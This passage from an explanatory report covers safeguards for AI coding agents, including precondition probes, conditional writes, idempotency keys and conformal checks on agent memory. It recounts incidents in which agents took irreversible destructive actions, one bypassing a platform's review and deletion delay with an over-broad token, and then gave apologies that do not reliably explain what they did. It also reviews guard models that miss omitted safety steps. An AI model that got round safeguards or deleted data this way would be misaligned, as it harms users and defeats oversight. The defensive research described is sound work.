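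An agent can avoid a check by taking a route that doesn't include it. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and its own agent submits destructive changes for a person to review. The PocketOS agent used neither and sent its request straight to Railway's servers. Railway's published reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the agent as having skipped past these protections.

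Written instructions didn't stop the agent either. It had been instructed not to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover deleting a database. Like Thea's page of advice about what to leave alone, the rule also worked only if the model followed it.

#### Narrower permissions

A limit on the token works whichever route the agent takes, because Railway's servers enforce it. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full control. Abdelwahab disputes this. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. Railway also separately lets outside apps ask a user for specific permissions. PocketOS had a token for the whole account, but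 Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

A project token might not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service, and a token limited to the production environment would have been enough for that. But by Abdelwahab's description, these tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which operations they allow, so that token could still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage, which is why Crane asks for limits by operation as well as by environment.

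Keeping the token out of reach would also have worked. The agent found it in a file on a developer's machine, and it was still valid long after the job it was made for. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens that aren't saved to disk, and the user chooses which projects the tool can access.

#### Backups that the same command cannot delete

Permissions can be wrong too, so the last protection is a copy of the data that the agent can't reach. PocketOS's own backups didn't meet that condition. Crane says they were stored in the same volume as the database, while Abdelwahab says the deletion also applied to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable. Either way, one command removed the customer's access to both the data and the backups.

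Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails. It's unclear from its statements whether it recovered the database from these or from the ordinary backups. Crane evidently didn't know about the disaster backups when he wrote his post, and customers can't plan around backups they don't know about. Railway's ordinary backups can be restored only to the same project and environment, so a company that wants a copy that can't be reached with its Railway tokens has to make one another way.

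Cooper attributed the incident to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, but Railway also changed its own system. A volume deleted through the programming interface now stays recoverable for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), and Abdelwahab says the company also delays deleting backups. Replit (2025), another platform where people build software with AI agents, had introduced a seven-day recovery period for deleted databases the previous October. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

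A delay makes a deletion reversible for a while, so a wrong guess does less damage. Huang and colleagues also distinguished reversible actions from irreversible ones, applying the strict rule only to actions their lunar rover couldn't undo. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time and the agent can't cancel the delay with the same token. PocketOS noticed almost immediately, but an archive that nobody opened for a week would be permanently deleted before anyone noticed.

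### How far to trust the agents' explanations

News reports widely quoted both agents' dramatic apologies. Crane calls his agent's answer a confession and treats it as evidence of which rules the agent broke. In the Hacker News discussion *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, the commenter pierrekin objected that asking a coding agent why it did something reflects a misunderstanding.

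The objection is a good one, because a language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. By that point, the conversation included the deletion, the rules against it and a user demanding to know what went wrong. A plausible admission of guilt was a likely continuation whether or not it described what had led to the command.

The claim that the PocketOS agent believed the deletion would stay within staging comes only from this later answer. Crane quotes the command and the apology, but nothing the agent wrote before it acted. The agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to.

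The Gemini agent said that its move commands had sent the files "to an unknown location". In *Another AI fail*, a discussion of the incident, a commenter called immutable pointed out that this doesn't make sense. It also conflicts with the AI Incident Database's description, in which the files overwrote one another. Someone trying to recover the files could search the disk for moved ones, but the search wouldn't find overwritten ones. The best chance of recovering those would be to stop using the disk, so that nothing else was written over what remained, and try file-recovery software.

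A log of the commands and their results, with a listing of the disk before and after, would be better evidence than either apology.

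## Checking an agent's tool call against the actual state before it runs

The Gemini and PocketOS agents could both have checked the actual state before acting, but nothing required them to. Software between a model and its tools can run such checks before every call, whatever the model does.

A tool call's preconditions usually concern files or records, so an agent can check each one with a read, such as a file lookup or a database query. Suppose an agent wants to move `report.txt` into the folder `archive`, using a command that overwrites files without confirmation. The move has three preconditions.

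| Precondition | Probe | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` exists | Look up `report.txt` | The command stops with an error |
| `archive` is a folder | Look up `archive` and its type | The report gets the name `archive`, replacing any file that already had it |
| `archive` contains no `report.txt` | Look up `archive/report.txt` | The new report replaces the old one |

Only the first of these failures produces an error. A probe can also be inconclusive. If the agent has no permission to look inside `archive`, for instance, it can't tell whether the third precondition holds, so the rule forbids the move.

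The agent can build some preconditions into the command itself. On most Linux systems, ending the destination of `mv` with a slash (`archive/`) makes the command fail if the folder doesn't exist, and the `-n` option stops it from replacing an existing file.

### Working out what a command takes for granted

Someone has to list the preconditions before software can test them. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, describe a program that does this for agents that fix bugs in Python projects. It handles each proposed call in four steps:

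1. Record the command, its arguments and the folder it will run in. If the command runs a Python script, read the script too.
2. Work out which statements the call depends on.
3. Test each statement with a read-only probe.
4. If any statement is false, send the agent a warning that names it.

Let φ(a) be the set of statements that call a depends on, and ψ(p, s) the result of testing statement p in state s. StateMirror flags the call if the following set contains anything:

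> H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

For example, `python reproduce.py` depends on that script being in the current folder. A script that begins with `from dvc import DVC` depends on a package called `dvc` that contains something called `DVC`. In one of the paper's examples, the package existed but didn't contain `DVC`, so StateMirror flagged the call before Python could raise an error. The statements to check also depend on the operation. Reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one requires only its parent folder.

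StateMirror flags a call only if a statement is definitely false. It leaves a statement out if it can't work out a path from the command, and lets the statement pass if a probe is inconclusive. Like the rules in *RoboSafe*, it treats unknowns as safe. This is reasonable for a bug-fixing agent working on a copy of the code, where a wrong guess usually ends in an error message, but it would be a bad policy for deletions.

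The Gemini agent's moves might have passed a check of this kind. The destination folder was missing, but its parent existed, so a program that treated each move as creating a new file would have found nothing wrong. The check needs to account for the agent's intention to move the files into a folder.

#### How often agents rely on something false

Shan and colleagues first examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a code repository. Of the 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (8%) relied on a false assumption, and 43.9% of the runs contained at least one such call. That share was 46.6% among runs that failed to fix the bug and 32.3% among those that succeeded. More than 85% of the false assumptions concerned files, folders or the names of Python packages and their contents.

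The team could follow what happened next in 1,606 cases. In 30.3% of them, the agent never successfully retried the command. In the others, a successful retry took a median of 3 steps and about 22,000 tokens.

Four fifths of the sampled runs had failed, which raises the overall figure, and the recordings came from a collection published in 2024. In 475 later runs with the model Qwen3.8, StateMirror found a call worth blocking in 79 (17%). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and StateMirror misses some cases, but newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

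#### What the probes add

The main test used 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had found that 1,401 of the calls relied on something false. The table compares StateMirror with three language models that judged each call from a summary of the repository, and with a version of StateMirror that flagged every statement it extracted without testing any of them.

| Method | Caught, of 1,401 | False alarms, of 1,107 | Median time per call |
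|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 1.5 ms |
| StateMirror without probes | 1,371 | 995 | 0.75 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 749 | 330 | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 759 | 427 | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 624 | 185 | 16.8 s |

StateMirror raised false alarms on 90% of the sound calls without the probes, but with them, 94% of its warnings were right. When it ran alongside SWE-agent on 385 tasks without blocking anything, it issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls then failed.

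StateMirror still missed 390 calls (28%). Of these misses, 288 arose before any probing, because StateMirror overlooked a precondition in the code or command or lacked a file it needed to read. The probes caused only 13. As with the household robots, it was much harder to list every precondition than to test the ones listed.

When Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 flagged calls with the warnings, the agents corrected 95. The team then replayed each of the 79 flagged Qwen3.8 runs up to the flagged call and let StateMirror block it. Blocking cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agents fixed 48 of the 79 bugs with or without it, probably because most of the blocked calls would have produced an error that the agent could recover from.

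The researchers found the calls for their main test by searching for error messages, so their results provide little evidence about calls that do damage without raising an error, like the moves that overwrote Gupta's files.

### Actions that go wrong without an error

To recognise a silent mistake, a tester has to know what the correct result would have been. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, therefore fixes the intended target of every action before running anything. Each trial can then end in three ways:

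- *Success*: the action has the intended effect.
- *Clean failure*: the action is refused or does nothing, and the agent finds out.
- *Silent failure*: the action has some other effect, and no error appears.

Before an action runs, a verifier approves it, blocks it or abstains. When the verifier abstains, it lets the action through without confirming that it is safe, sometimes with a warning. The rule A(a) ⊆ K would instead block the action if the verifier abstained on anything that matters for safety.

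#### Shell commands

Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. The 1,986 valid commands came from a public collection of examples written by people. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by breaking commands in one of four ways, with equal numbers of each: using the name of a program that didn't exist, malforming the syntax, inventing a long option, or inventing a short option. The verifier refused 95.8% of the invalid commands and 10.0% of the valid ones.

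The 95.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Althoubi confirmed missing programs with `which` and syntax errors with `bash -n`, and the verifier used the same commands to detect them. It was therefore bound to catch every error of these two kinds, which made up half of the invalid commands. The verifier caught 91.6% of the invented options, but the test and the verifier both relied on the programs' help texts for these. This makes it hard to accept the paper's description of its test as independent of the verifier.

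The 10.0% rate is more informative because the valid commands came from elsewhere. All 198 wrongly refused commands used real options that the verifier hadn't found in the help text. Althoubi reduced the rate to 7.0% by having the verifier abstain on options written as a single dash followed by several letters, which are ambiguous. This change missed no additional errors, but the test contained no errors involving such options. For practical use, Althoubi suggests blocking commands with bad syntax or missing programs, and only warning about unfamiliar options.

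#### Code edits

The second test is more convincing. It used 640 edits to 224 Python files, in several formats. Some formats quote the code to replace, while others give only its line numbers or the name of a function. Althoubi introduced mismatches in indentation and position, as can happen if a file changes after an agent reads it. The table shows the results.

| How the edit identifies its target | Success | Silent failure |
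|---|---|---|
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (quotes the surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

An edit that quotes the code it replaces has a built-in precondition, because it fails if that code isn't in the file. An edit that replaces lines 40 to 52 has no such condition, so if the code has shifted by one line, it replaces the wrong 13 lines and reports success. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files had two functions with the same name.

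Approximate matching succeeded most often, but its silent failure rate rose to 39% when an edit changed several places at once and each quotation was shorter. Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the next best match by at least 0.20. It had one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the mismatched single-place edits, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. After a refused edit, the agent needs another attempt, whereas a misplaced edit may stay in the file unnoticed. Undoing changes after an error wouldn't help with misplaced edits, because a silent failure raises no error.

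The experiment doesn't show how often real agents make these mistakes, since Althoubi created the errors. The only real model output in the paper was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid. The verifier also can't detect when a well-formed action is a bad idea. The PocketOS agent's deletion command was valid and named a volume that existed, so a verifier of this kind would have allowed it.

### Actions that a written policy still requires

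Some tool calls are safe only if the agent also does something else. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes AgentGuardUtil, a checker for voice assistants that control a car's windows, climate and navigation. At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the written policy into rules, some of which a program can run.

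One rule says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. The executable version specifies the tool that reads the window positions, the values to examine, the test (more than 20) and the call that closes a window. Before the assistant acts on a draft, AgentGuardUtil does the following:

1. Take the latest reading of the windows.
2. Apply the effects of everything the assistant has done since then, followed by the actions in the draft. If an effect can't be predicted or an action failed, mark the values involved as unknown.
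3. Apply the rule to this projected state and list the actions it requires.
4. Remove those the assistant has already done or included in the draft. Return the rest to the model, with the readings that triggered them.

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, one rear window is closed and the other is 10% open. The table shows the projected positions for three drafts.

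| Window | Draft A: turn on the air conditioning | Draft B: open all windows to 50% and turn it on | Draft C: turn it on and close both front windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Passenger | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| First rear | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Second rear | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Still owed | Close both front windows | Close all windows | Nothing |

Checking the current positions would be enough for draft A but not for draft B, because opening the windows creates most of the violation. AgentGuardUtil finds the violation by testing the state that the draft would produce.

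If the assistant has never read the window positions, another check stops it from turning on the air conditioning until it has. The missing reading is an observation obligation, like the unseen voxels around a drone's hitpoint. But this check tests only whether the assistant has *ever* taken the reading. The paper doesn't explain how a rule treats a value that a later action has made unknown. Under the strict rule, the assistant would have to read it again.

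The checker can also let a bad draft through if one of its checks crashes, because a crashed check produces no objection. The same can happen at the revision limit, where the published algorithm prompts the model for one more revision and releases it without checking it.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered their system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks, three attempts at each, and Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. The system succeeded on all three attempts in 16 tasks, compared with 15 for the organizers' baseline, and at least once in 24 tasks, compared with 20. The difference of one task is too small to mean much. They also don't report running the same model without the checks, so the checks may not be responsible for the improvement. The increases in token use and response time are clearer. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens instead of 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2,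 which is a long time for a driver to wait.

The system did best on tasks likely to make the assistant invent something, where 90% of attempts succeeded. A program can easily check whether an identifier appeared in an earlier result. The system did worst on ambiguous requests, where 50% succeeded, because a program can check whether the driver said yes but not whether the assistant should have asked.

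#### Safety steps that agents leave out

Most coding agents have no written policy that lists what they are required to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often such agents omit a necessary safety step. In one example, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a web application. The feature worked and none of the agent's actions was forbidden, but the agent hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie could still be used.

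The researchers tested whether agents' working code for programming tasks was also secure. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of runs had a security failure involving an omitted step, and 30.00% had one involving a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A run could count in both groups. Another language model labeled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

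They then tested whether *guard models*, language models that monitor an agent for unsafe behavior, would notice. The test used 240 recorded runs that two software engineers had reviewed. Half had no omissions, and the other half had 339 in total. The table shows some of the results for the runs with omissions.

| Model | Omitted steps found | Runs with exactly the right list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% |
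| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% |
| Qwen3Guard, the best existing guard model | 5.60% | 0.83% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 21.67% |

The first two rows show the best results among the 14 existing models, both from general-purpose models. The existing guard models missed almost everything, perhaps because their training focused on forbidden actions. Feng and colleagues trained ObligationGuard on 40,000 synthetic examples of omitted steps. When it advised a coding agent, the share of tasks completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, a large improvement that still left about five in six tasks not completed securely.

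Models missed more omissions when the need for a step had arisen long before the end of the run. Five general-purpose models found 42.82% of omissions on average if the earliest need arose within the last four actions, but 25.48% if it arose more than 16 actions before the end. They also found a smaller share when a run had several omissions, falling from 58.33% with one omission to 23.56% with five.

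If a program recorded each required follow-up step as soon as it arose, such as deleting a decrypted file after the agent creates one, the step would still be on record 16 actions later. AgentGuardUtil works roughly this way, but only for policies that somebody has written down.

### When the state changes between the check and the call

A check shows only what was true when it ran. Suppose an agent finds no `report.txt` in `archive` and prepares to move a file of that name there, but another program saves one first. The move then overwrites the new file, even though the check was correct at the time. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. A robot moving among people has the same problem, because someone may step onto floor it has already seen to be clear.

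Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of the problem in language-model agents. They examined 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, one tool call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged.

The study tested three defenses. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences of calls reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third defense combined two calls into one tool so that the model no longer ran between them, which cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks. With all three defenses, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

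A gap of 0.07 seconds is much harder for an attacker to exploit, but another program can still change the data in that time. Web browsers have a similar limitation. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a page can change while the model is deciding what to click, and that a browser offers no way to check the page and click in a single step. Checking again just before the click reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

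#### Writing only if nothing has changed

Databases can close the gap for a single record. Each record carries a version number that increases with every change. Suppose an agent reads version 17 of a data snapshot, sees that it has passed validation and wants to promote it to general use. It can send a *conditional write*:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 42 AND version = 17
```

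The database checks the version and makes the change in one step. If another program has changed the snapshot, the version is now 18, so no record matches and the command changes nothing. The agent can then read the record again and reconsider.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of guarding writes for 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or revoking a user's access. In the tests, a second program changed the data between the check and the write. An ordinary check followed by an unconditional write was unsafe in 45.5% of trials, the same as with no check. The change was harmful in five of the 11 test conditions, also 45.5%, so the check appears to have prevented none of the unsafe writes.

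The version check allowed no unsafe writes in these tests, but it blocked many safe ones. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a conditional write that tests the relevant facts (for instance, `validation = 'passed'` instead of `version = 17`). The table shows how each check responds to a change in the snapshot example.

| Change after the agent reads version 17 | New version | Version check | Check of the facts |
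|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates an unrelated field | 18 | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Allows | Allows |

When the changes were harmless, the version check blocked 80% of writes and the check of the facts blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write under the conditions they were built for. But the check of the facts works only if someone has listed every fact that matters. The version check needs no such list for facts in the record itself, because any change to the record triggers it.

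The software that runs the agent also has to supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues let the model write the number into its request, models sometimes gave a different number from the one they had seen, and the database accepted the write if the record had since advanced to that number. As a result, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number in 43.7% of its requests. There were no unsafe writes when the software used the version it had recorded during the read.

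#### Effects in more than one place

A conditional write protects only what its condition covers. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards outside the listed conditions, and the check of the facts missed all five. Suppose a separate authorization service stores the right to promote a snapshot. If somebody revokes that right just before the write, the snapshot is still at version 17 and still validated, so both checks allow the promotion.

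A database transaction can protect several records together, as long as they are in the same database. But an agent might cancel an order by updating the order record, refunding a card and emailing the customer, and a version check on the order can't make the refund or the email conditional. If the agent refunds the card first and the order update then fails, the customer has been refunded for an order that wasn't cancelled. Updating the order first is safer, but the refund may then fail, leaving the order cancelled but the customer without a refund.

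The other program may also be another agent. *CoAgent* (2026) describes agents that share files, database tables and online services, where each may act on information that another has since changed. A database can't block some of these mistakes, because the agent making them writes nothing to it. In a pilot described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a ticket twice. A second agent read the first version and passed its decision on to others without writing to the database. This happened in 3% of sessions with a read-only agent of this kind.

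One proposed remedy is to lock the data before reading it, so that other programs can't change it until the agent has finished. This works when every program that might change the data respects the lock. But those programs have to wait, and a language model can take many seconds to decide.

### Calls whose outcome is uncertain

A call that passed every check can still time out. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the call took effect, so it can't know whether to try again, however well it reasons.

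Wang distinguishes two remedies. One is to let the agent check the result to find out which case it is in. The other is to make the same next step safe in both cases. The agent can do this with an *idempotency key*, a label that it attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. A server that supports such keys carries out the request only once, however many copies arrive.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines both remedies. After an uncertain result, its software tests a *postcondition*, a statement that should be true if the call worked, such as "the invoice exists and shows the right amount". The agent moves on if the postcondition is true and retries with the same key if it is false. If the software can't tell, it waits and tests again. The test has to cover the amount because the first attempt may have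 created the invoice without filling it in.

A simulator test covered two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 72% of customer runs and 76% of invoice runs. Checking the actual state first reduced both figures to 20%. It also raised the completion rate for customer tasks from 64% to 100%.

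The remaining duplicates show that a check after execution can also be wrong. Many services take time to show a change, so the software may check too early, find no change and retry. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, versus about 28% for the full method and 42% for simple retrying. The version without retries also completed slightly more tasks than the full method, so retrying may have done more harm than good in that test.

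Wang's experiments compared stronger and weaker tool interfaces with three language models. When the server completed a request but its reply was lost, interfaces with features such as idempotency keys reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. When data or permissions had changed since the agent planned its action, conditional writes and similar guards reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 points. Wang counted a safe refusal as correct in those cases because completing the task would have been wrong.

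Checking results afterwards reduced false reports about what the agent had done by 27.8 points. The benefit varied by model and was zero for GPT-5.6 Sol because it already reported uncertain results cautiously. Wang caused all these faults deliberately, so the figures show how well each feature works when a fault occurs, not how often faults occur in practice.

None of these methods can replace a check before an irreversible action, because they only establish whether the call took effect. If an agent deletes the wrong volume, finding out afterwards doesn't bring the data back, and an idempotency key only keeps the agent from repeating the deletion.

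A check after the call might not reveal the mistake. After the PocketOS deletion, a natural check would have been whether the volume with that ID still existed. It didn't, so the agent could have reported success. To catch the error, the agent had to find out what the ID referred to before deleting the volume.

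## Deciding whether an agent's memory is reliable enough to act on

An agent that works with the same people for months keeps a *memory*, a store of notes from earlier sessions, so that it doesn't have to look everything up again each time. The notes might record that a certain folder holds only temporary files or that reports go to a certain address. A note can be correct when the agent writes it and wrong by the time the agent uses it.

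Language models often fail to notice that a remembered fact is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests. In scenarios like the Seattle one, it answered correctly 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but it objected only 30% of the time when a question assumed the old fact was still true.

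An agent can also retrieve the right note and fail to act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on facts that changed between sessions. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. The retrieved notes could also include the old value, with nothing to show which was newer.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) moves the decision about whether to act from the model to a system between the agent and its tools. The system keeps every interpretation of the evidence that is still plausible and allows an action only if it would be safe under all of them. Otherwise, the agent must gather more evidence or fall back.

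### A remembered folder and a remembered address

In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to delete temporary files and email a note saying the work is finished. According to the agent's memory, the folder `/work/run/latest` is disposable and `ops@example.org` is the approved recipient. A directory listing shows recent files in the folder, but not whether the path is now a *symbolic link*, an entry that leads to another folder. The agent also has no recent record of where the address came from.

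Akewar and Ranjan call each interpretation a *world*. It describes only the facts that affect whether an action is safe.

| World | Folder | Address | Deleting the folder | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As remembered | Still temporary | Valid | Safe | Safe |
| Folder repurposed | Now holds shared results | Valid | Unsafe | Safe |
| Address wrong | Still temporary | Replaced, or planted by an attacker | Safe | Unsafe |

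The paper doesn't say what the folder contains in the last world, so the table assumes that it is still temporary.

Let W be the set of plausible worlds. The worlds that block an action a are

> U(a) = {ω ∈ W : a is unsafe in ω}

The system certifies a only if U(a) is empty. Here "folder repurposed" blocks the deletion and "address wrong" blocks the email, so the agent may do neither. This holds even if "as remembered" is by far the most likely world, just as the coastguard robot couldn't move south even though it was probably on the square where moving south was safe.

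Two checks can rule out the possible situations that block the action. One finds out who owns the path and whether it is a link, without following the link. The other looks up the address in a directory of approved contacts.

| What the agent finds | Worlds left | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The path is an ordinary folder that it owns | As remembered, address wrong | Delete |
| The address is current | As remembered, folder repurposed | Send |
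| Both | As remembered | Delete and send |

Asking the user "are you sure?" might not answer either question, because the user may be relying on the same outdated facts. If the folder turns out to be shared, the agent could propose moving the files somewhere they can be recovered instead of deleting them.

### Which interpretations count as plausible

W must be large enough to include the true world, but if it includes every conceivable world, the agent can never act. SafeCommit starts with a list of candidate worlds drawn from the agent's notes, observations and tool results. A language model may suggest some of them. SafeCommit removes any worlds that contradict hard evidence, for example by implying an impossible timestamp, and scores the rest. A world gets a higher score if it fits the evidence poorly, for instance because it relies on an old note or disagrees with a recent tool result.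 SafeCommit drops worlds that score above a cut-off.

The cut-off comes from *conformal calibration*, a general method that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for all kinds of prediction. Applied to worlds, it works as follows:

1. Collect n past cases in which somebody has established the true world. Nobody may have used these cases to design the score.
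2. Score the true world in each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable chance of dropping the true world. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every world that scores no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 past cases and α = 5%, the cut-off is the score in position 100 × 0.95 = 95.

This works because, if the new case arose in the same way as the 99 old ones, the score of its true world is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It exceeds the cut-off only if it is among the top five, which has a 5% chance. The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities.

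The argument doesn't depend on how good the score is. Even random scores would keep the true world 95% of the time, but they would also keep so many false worlds that the agent could rarely act.

The guarantee requires enough past cases. With 18 cases and α = 5%, the formula calls for the 19th score, which doesn't exist. The cut-off must then be infinite, so that every proposed world stays. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) follows this rule for image and text classifiers. SafeCommit's formula uses the highest available score instead, which breaks the guarantee. With 10 past cases, for example, the new true world has a 1 in 11 chance (9.1%) of scoring higher than all of them.

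SafeCommit's tests used 2,000 cases, so the problem didn't arise there. It could arise for rare kinds of action, which may need their own cut-off because the 5% is an average over all cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the fields of agents' tool calls. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as an email's recipient, made up about 12% of the total. If every error fell in these fields, a 1% limit on errors across all fields would allow errors in about 8% of them. A separate 1% limit for one type of field requires at least 99 past cases of that type, and the researchers had at most 22 for fields containing credentials, such as passwords.

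### From plausible worlds to a limit on unsafe actions

The limit follows in two steps. SafeCommit acts only if the action is safe in every world in W, so if W contains the true world, the action is safe in reality. An unsafe action is therefore possible only when W lacks the true world:

> P(unsafe action) ≤ P(true world is not in W) ≤ α

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a reason to require that an action be safe in every retained world, even the unlikely ones. It shows that if an agent knows only how often the set of retained worlds contains the true one, and wants to avoid bad outcomes with high probability, it should judge each action by its worst outcome in the set.

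The rule also gives some protection against planted memories. A convincing false record adds a world to W, and an extra world can only block actions. To get a harmful action certified, an attacker has to make the true world look so implausible that the system drops it from W, perhaps by planting many records that contradict it.

But the proof assumes that the system has correct information about which actions are safe in each world. Designers have to supply this information separately for files, email and anything else the agent can change. If they forget that an attachment might be confidential, the system can certify a harmful email even though W contains the right world. A household robot with an incomplete list of effects has the same weakness.

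### Choosing what to check next

Each world has a weight for how likely it seems, and an action's *blocking weight* is the total weight of the worlds that make it unsafe. Akewar and Ranjan score a probe by how much it should reduce this weight, for whichever action benefits most, per unit of cost:

> score of probe = largest expected reduction in blocking weight / cost of probe

Suppose the weights are 60 for "as remembered", 30 for "folder repurposed" and 10 for "address wrong". The link check has a 70% chance of finding an ordinary folder, which would cut the deletion's blocking weight from 30 to 0. Otherwise the weight stays at 30, so the expected reduction is 0.7 × 30 = 21. The address lookup has a 90% chance of cutting the email's blocking weight from 10 to 0, an expected reduction of 9. If both probes take the same effort, the agent checks the link first. If the link check takes three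 times as much effort as the lookup, its expected reduction per unit of effort falls to 7, below the lookup's 9, and the agent looks up the address first.

The calculation has to keep the original weights after the probe. If it rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 100, every probe would score zero, because updated probabilities always average to the original ones.

A more common approach is to choose the probe expected to reduce uncertainty the most, which is the one with the highest *information gain*. Suppose a third probe would reveal which of eight equally likely programs wrote the recent files, yielding 3 bits of information compared with 0.88 for the link check. If the answer doesn't rule out either blocking world, it brings the agent no closer to acting, so SafeCommit scores the probe zero. The idea of choosing tests by whether they help with a decision predates language-model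 agents. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) chooses tests that quickly leave only hypotheses for which one decision would succeed, whether or not they identify the correct hypothesis.

The agent keeps probing until it can certify an action, no remaining probe scores above a set minimum, or it runs out of probes. In the last two cases, it can wait if new evidence is due, ask a person if it needs approval, or give up if no safe action seems possible.

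### Results in simulation

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit on simulated episodes, each with three to six worlds and three possible actions. Each probe checked whether a given world was the true one and always returned the correct result. In each of ten runs, they calibrated on 2,000 episodes and tested on 4,000 others, with α = 5% and at most two probes per episode.

| Method | Unsafe action | Task completed | Fell back | Probes per episode |
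|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one random world, then act on the best guess | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Fall back if the top worlds score similarly | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement over guessing came from making any check at all. A single random probe removed almost nine tenths of the unsafe actions, and SafeCommit, which was allowed more than one probe, removed nearly half of the rest. When limited to one probe, SafeCommit acted unsafely in 2.6% of episodes, completed 95.1% and fell back in 2.4%. It completed as many tasks as the random method, and its fallback rate was about equal to the reduction in unsafe actions. Allowing a second probe let it complete nearly all the remaining tasks, and allowing four made no further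 difference.

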